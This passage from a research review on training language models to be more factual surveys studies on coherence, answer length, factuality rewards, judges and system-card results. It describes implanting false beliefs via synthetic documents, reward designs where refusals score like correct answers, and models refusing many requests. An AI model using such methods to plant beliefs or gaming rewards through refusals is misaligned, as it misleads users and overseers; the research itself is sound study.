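Agreement rose in every case, and the gain transferred to the other dataset, while accuracy changed by no more than four points in either direction. The study reports no error bars, so the small changes in accuracy could be noise. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers for Natural Questions made the model much less accurate. Accuracy fell to 22.0% and judged agreement to 36.2%, even though the overlap in wording rose from 14.2% to 37.1%.

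These results don't rule out the possibility that training made the answers vaguer. The judge gave each answer a single verdict and did not count correct claims, so a less informative answer could still pass. The answers were also short for a test of long-form writing, since training capped them at 64 tokens, or a few sentences. On Natural Questions, overlap with the reference answers fell from 26.9% to 23.5% after Con-RAG training, which might mean the answers left out useful content.

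### Betting against a model's probabilities

A model can give the same yes-or-no answer to two questions while its probabilities contradict each other. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, detects this by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a claim costs the probability the model gives it and pays 1 if the claim is true. The model's probabilities are exploitable if a bettor can profit whatever the truth is.

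Say that a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. A bettor sells half a share in each and receives 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10. In general,

exploitability = max over bets x of min over possible worlds w of Σ x(c) × (w(c) − q(c))

Here q(c) is the probability of claim c, w(c) is 1 if c is true in world w and 0 otherwise, and x(c) is the number of shares bought, negative for sales. The bettor can trade at most one share in total. The result also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. In the example, moving each probability by 0.10 gives 60% and 40%, which sum to 100%.

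Dragonevskiy proves that even perfect next-token prediction can produce exploitable probabilities. Suppose that half of the writers in a corpus assert a claim and half deny it. Three-quarters of those who assert it write informally, and three-quarters of those who deny it write formally. An ideal predictor then gives the claim a probability of 75% in an informal context and 25% in a formal one. More data won't change this, because both numbers are correct predictions of the corpus. But a user's writing style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true, so a model that answers questions should give the same probability in both cases.

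Four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gave nearly coherent probabilities within a single question format. Across a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model was coherent about capital cities but not about mountain heights or river lengths, which suggests that format matters most when a model is unsure.

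Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model on true and false claims, with an added penalty equal to the bettor's profit. Profits from bets on negations almost disappeared, but two of the four runs collapsed. The collapsed models either gave every claim a probability near 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both patterns are coherent, so the bettor could not profit from them.

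The remedy was a truth anchor, a penalty of (p − t)² on claims whose truth is known. Here p is the probability the model gives the claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table shows averages over ten training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
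| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and truth anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, truth anchor and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

With the anchor, eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the others narrowly missed it. The anchor alone did not reduce the profit across formats, so that reduction came from the bettor. Nearly all of the gain in factual accuracy came from training on facts, and the bettor and anchor together added less than two points. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a model that consistently described the Earth as flat would offer no guaranteed profit.

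Imposing coherence without training also had mixed effects. Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained model's probabilities just enough to make them coherent. Accuracy on claims paired with their negations rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but accuracy on pairs of differently worded claims fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because the adjustment sometimes pulled a good estimate towards a bad one.

The largest Qwen model needed different settings from the smallest. With the settings chosen for the smallest model, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51.3% in one of four runs. Four later runs with a weaker bettor or a stronger anchor all stayed stable. Even before training, the largest model gave most claims a probability close to 0% or 100%, whether or not it could know the answer, so its near-perfect coherence within a single format was partly due to overconfidence.

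## How far do the gains carry over to open-ended writing?

Training for factuality usually makes long answers more accurate, but it tends to make them shorter, and some of the gain comes from refusals. The gains may not carry over to everyday use, where users want long answers as well as short ones, ask about subjects outside the training set, and need even facts mentioned in passing to be right. Users also rely on much larger models than most researchers train.

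### Why longer answers contain more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share of correct claims fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

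Accuracy drops early in the text. The first sentence of a biography often gives little more than a profession and a birth date, and 97.1% of its claims were correct. Accuracy fell to 92.0% in the second sentence and averaged 90.8% across everything after the first. The text after the first sentence contained about 60 claims, so between five and six of them were false.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that errors lead to more errors, because a model reads its own text as it writes. They changed a detail in the opening sentence, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The second sentence scored 91.5% instead of 92.0%, and the text after the first sentence as a whole scored slightly higher than without the change. In ordinary biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be false when the one before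 it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), with no clear effect on claims further on. However, few later claims are likely to depend on a birth date, so a wrong profession might cause more errors.

A test with GPT-4o gave little support to the second explanation, that a long preceding text makes accurate writing harder. The model wrote 200 words about each person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 words to about 400 lowered accuracy in the career section only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

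The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well, had the most support. GPT-4o was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. For example, its accuracy on early life and personal life was 85.4% when one answer covered both topics and 82.5% when each had its own long answer. The explanation also fits the results of standard DPO, which made biographies longer mostly by adding false claims.

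When a model writes a summary, the facts it needs are in the source document. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unfaithful statements in summaries of long documents are concentrated near the end. A shortage of remembered facts is a less likely cause of these errors than of errors in writing from memory, so training that fixes one kind of error may not fix the other.

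### From short answers to long ones

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on short and long questions together. The short questions came from TriviaQA and a set of maths problems, a quarter of which had no solution. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. An answer in the wrong format lost 0.2.

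The long questions came in two settings. In one, the model received a web document of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and answered from it, for instance by summarising it or explaining the effects of an event. In the other, it wrote from memory, answering TriviaQA questions that a language model had made open-ended. The researchers chose questions that MiMo got right in some but not all of eight attempts. In their example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain why he is called "The King of Clay". The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, could consult search results on the subject, but the model in training could not.

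The reward for long answers was

reward = G − 0.2 × F − 0.2 × D

- G is 1 if every claim has support and 0 if even one does not.
- F is 1 if the text is garbled or repetitive, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some, and 0 for a rich answer.

A bare but correct answer therefore scores 0.8 and a detailed correct one scores 1, while a single unsupported claim lowers the score by a full point. Adding detail is worthwhile only if the added claims have at least an 80% chance of all being right. A model can add up to 11 claims if each is right 98% of the time, but only two if each is right 90% of the time.

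The table shows results after 140 training steps for the version in which the judge checked a summary of the model's reasoning. "Error-free" is the share of answers with no unsupported claims.

| Test | Model | Correct share of claims | Claims per answer | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | Qwen | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| Biographies (FActScore) | MiMo | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 1.0% → 10.0% |
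| Varied subjects (LongFact) | Qwen | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
| Varied subjects (LongFact) | MiMo | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 32.0% → 51.5% |
| Supplied document (Facts Grounding) | Qwen | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 47.1% → 79.4% |
| Supplied document (Facts Grounding) | MiMo | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 35.0% → 79.4% |

Multiplying the two middle columns gives the number of correct claims. In Qwen's biographies, correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1, while false ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. In every other row, the number of correct claims fell. When Qwen was given a document, for example, it fell from about 7.1 to 3.9.

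The size of Qwen's gain on biographies is uncertain. In a second version, where the judge ignored the reasoning, only 52.2% of claims were correct, compared with 75.7% in the first, yet the share of error-free answers was almost the same (44.0%). The test had only 100 biographies, so a few long answers could change the share of correct claims a lot.

Refusals also count as error-free. The researchers checked by hand and found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests, which could account for most of the 44.2%. Wang and colleagues think the models learned this caution from the short questions and carried it over to long ones. But the reward for long answers could have taught it directly. The judge's instructions don't require support for disclaimers, so a refusal could earn 0.8, the same as a bare correct answer. The researchers did not train a model on short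 questions alone, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

They also tried two other ways to stop answers from getting shorter. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't help, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. Rewarding the number of claims made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

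There is less evidence on open-ended writing for methods that teach facts through pretraining text, because the main tests of AFCS and WikiExpert score only short answers. Short-answer results can be a poor guide to open-ended writing, as Miao and Kearns' experiment with T5 showed.

### From trained subjects to new ones

A model's caution carries over to new subjects more easily than its knowledge does. Wang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA questions and also tested on SimpleQA, whose facts are more obscure.

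| Test | Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| TriviaQA | MiMo | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |
| SimpleQA | MiMo | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% |

Wrong answers fell sharply on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points on TriviaQA but changed by less than a point on SimpleQA. MiMo's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell quickly during its first 40 training steps, but its accuracy barely changed until later.

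A model's caution may still depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend including the instruction whenever the model is used. Users who omit it might get little benefit from this kind of training.

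Newman and colleagues still provide the best evidence on whether gains in long answers carry over to new subjects. Their training on filtered biographies also made plot summaries and medical descriptions more precise. Con-RAG's gains in agreement carried over to a second dataset, although accuracy barely changed. Neither result shows that a model learned facts about the new subjects, since both could come from a general tendency to make safer claims.

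### From direct questions to incidental mentions

A model can answer a question correctly and still get the same fact wrong in another task. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 false claims, because these make it easy to tell what the training added. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

For each claim, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where the claim was true, then 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they either put the claim in a persuasive prompt or used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected parameters directly.

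The researchers asked about the claim only indirectly. Some prompts were practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others concerned consequences of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, or called for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. The results therefore show which version a model relied on, not how often the fact came up.

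Models trained on the documents used the false claims consistently in practical tasks, except the blatantly false ones. The claims also affected answers to questions several steps removed from them. For instance, training on a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting also worked on these tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

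When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A benchmark of only direct questions would not have shown this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording helps a model answer questions about a fact, and this experiment suggests that varied contexts help the model use the fact elsewhere.

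Most of the implanted claims also survived challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the false claim, while models that had only read it in a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning did not help either, as Qwen3-32B switched between the false and true versions in no more than about 10% of cases when instructed to look for contradictions and given up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

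Claims that conflict with basic knowledge took hold less well. One model, taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, used this false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the error. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted fairly well how firmly that version would take hold. A true statement that contradicts a popular misconception could be hard to teach for the same reason, though the experiments didn't test this.

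Explicitly labelling every training document as false had surprisingly little effect. It weakened the model's belief in blatantly false claims, but the model still absorbed plausible ones, which suggests that labelling is a poor protection against misinformation. Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible had no strong effect either.

The method has two drawbacks for teaching true facts: it can make a model bring up a fact where it doesn't belong, and it can be expensive. After training on false claims about an ALS drug, a model might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special tag reduced this problem but did not remove it. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with the model that wrote most of them, so a million claims would cost about $80 million.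 Cheaper models and fewer documents would lower the cost, and models started treating plausible claims as true after only 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Nobody appears to have run tests like these on a model trained with factuality rewards. The closest evidence on incidental facts in deployed models comes from programming. When a model writes code, it often names packages (ready-made software for the program to download), and some of them do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 prompts each. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, and the best model's rate was about the same as that of the best one from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo. The five included small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, but none from GPT-6's generation.

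Refusals complicate this comparison too. GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it named than any other model tested, but it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

### From research models to deployed ones

Most of the training experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Slocum and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a data-level method still works in larger models. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones adopted the false claims in the training data at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The method also worked well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though the researchers had to train it on invented conversations instead of documents.

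Larger models also have fewer errors to remove. About 90% of the claims in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies were correct, while small research models often start below 40%. A method that halves the number of false claims and keeps all the correct ones would raise the share of correct claims from 40% to about 57% for a small model, but only from 90% to about 95% for GPT-4o.

Developers publish factuality results for deployed models, but not the matched comparisons that would show what caused them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning. These conversations are closer to everyday use than quiz questions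 are. But if some of the flagged answers came from Sol, the selection would favour Astra, because even an equally accurate model would make some of its mistakes in other conversations.

OpenAI also reports results on HealthBench Professional, which scores open-ended answers for clinicians against a list of criteria. Longer answers can meet more criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. With this adjustment, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5, with answers of nearly the same length. The criteria cover more than factual accuracy, so the score is a weak measure of how many claims were false.

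The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, got 0.8% of claims wrong on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, but that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because an answer makes many claims.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that the model must answer from memory. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get this score with 70% right, 13% wrong and 17% declined, or with 78.5% right, 21.5% wrong and none declined. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, and the two models scored about the same.

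Even a leading model can know more facts than its rivals without being better at avoiding false claims. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the previous release, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recall on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers on questions it didn't get right. Anthropic also found that another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases.

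None of these results can be credited specifically to training data or to later feedback. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it cited advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The model's system card credits the choice of pretraining data and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning with better alignment, but not with fewer factual errors. Anthropic describes filtering, synthetic data and post-training only in general terms. Separating the effects of data and feedback would require comparing versions of the same model that differ in only one of these steps, and developers of leading models don't publish such comparisons.

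### Comparing gains across studies

The table lists the studies of long answers that report precision before and after training. The figures are for biographies, except those from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which are averages over six tests, and those from Li and colleagues, which are for LongWiki. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Type | Starting model | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Abstention |
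|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own claims chosen by a probe (Newman and colleagues) | Data | Mistral, 7B | 29.6% → 76.6% | 18.7 → 8.0 | 1.2% → 29.3% |
| UNIT-cut (Becker and colleagues) | Data | Qwen 3 4B after ordinary SFT | 36.0% → 45.1% | 10.1 → 10.1 | 0.8% → 0.6% |
| Recall Rewrite (Becker and colleagues) | Data | Qwen 3 4B after ordinary SFT | 36.0% → 56.2% | 10.1 → 5.1 | 0.8% → 50.4% |
| FLAME (Lin and colleagues) | Both | Llama 2 70B after SFT and DPO | 42.3% → 47.9% | 24.6 → 25.9 | – |
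| DPO ranked by Wikipedia (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues) | Feedback | Llama 2 7B after SFT | 68.7% → 88.0% | 13.5 → 19.3 | – |
| Precision and relevance (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*) | Feedback | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | – |
| Checklist and truth estimate (Li and colleagues) | Feedback | Qwen2.5 14B base | 43.5% → 55.2% | Recall: 66.1% → 68.1% | – |
| Claim checks and refusals (Wang and colleagues) | Feedback | Qwen3-4B | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | – → about 30% |

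Becker and colleagues average their claim counts over all 500 requests, including refusals. Recall Rewrite's drop from 10.1 to 5.1 correct claims comes entirely from those refusals, since the 248 biographies the model wrote contained about 10.3 each.

The feedback methods in the table increased correct claims or recall, while the data-level methods did not. This advantage is real but probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the starting models differ and some of the rewards explicitly favoured detail or relevance. The table also omits less favourable results, such as MiMo's biographies, in which correct claims fell from 3.8 to 3.1. Abstention figures are missing for most of the feedback methods, so it is unclear how many questions those models stopped answering.

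Length also makes precision harder to compare. GPT-4o's precision rose four points when it wrote 100 words instead of 500, without any training. A fair comparison would therefore hold length fixed or test each trained model against the original at several lengths. Newman and colleagues came close to such a comparison by training on randomly filtered text, which produced more than half of the total gain.

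The table omits Self-Improving Pretraining because its long-form results are win rates between pairs of answers. It also omits the study of rubric rewards, *From Refuse to Richness*, because that study reports the share of fully grounded answers instead of precision.

### Can automatic judges support the comparison?

Automatic checkers are good enough to detect large gains within a study, but not to rank methods from different studies. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies, using anything they could find on the internet, and then compared three automatic checkers with the majority verdict.

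| Checker | Evidence it uses | Agreement with people | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89.3% | $0.07 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it rejects true claims that are missing from the subject's Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. Min and colleagues had found much closer agreement between automatic and human scores, but they compared averages, and their annotators also used only Wikipedia. BAFE is Zhao and colleagues' own method, so an outside test would be useful.

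A judge that makes errors at the same rates for both models understates the gain from one to the other. Suppose it rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. If 50% of the first model's claims are true and 70% of the second's are, the measured scores are 45% and 59%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20, though the better model still scores higher.

Training can also change the judge's error rate, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true both before and after training, but the model learns to choose facts that Wikipedia covers. If the judge now rejects only 5% of true claims instead of 20%, the score rises from 52% to 61%. A nine-point gain could therefore occur without any improvement in accuracy when the same kind of checker provides both the reward and the test score. This effect alone could not produce a 47-point gain, because accepting every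 true claim would add only 12 points in this example.

Using a different judge for testing reduces this risk. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in training but tested biographies and LongFact with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. Those gains are therefore more convincing than the ones on Facts Grounding, where GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing. The choice of judge also affects training, as early experiments that used Gemini Flash for the reward gave worse results, apparently because it was less strict.

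A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade examples of bad behaviour and told it either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. It graded the examples about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when it was told they were Claude's. The bias is small and the test did not involve checking facts, but the result is one more reason to use a judge from another developer.

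Text-similarity measures are a poor substitute for checking claims. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that they can understate the differences human raters see between models by a factor of up to 28. This matters most for consistency methods such as Con-RAG, whose reward is based on overlap in wording.

Differences in scoring between studies can be larger than the gains. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues measured 68.7% precision for biographies from Llama 2 7B after SFT, while Lin and colleagues measured 44.7% for the 70B version, even though the larger model should have learned more facts. The two studies differed in the people they covered, their training examples and their checking programs. To rank the methods in the table, researchers would have to run the trained models on the same prompts, check the claims with the same program, and have people verify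 a sample from each model.
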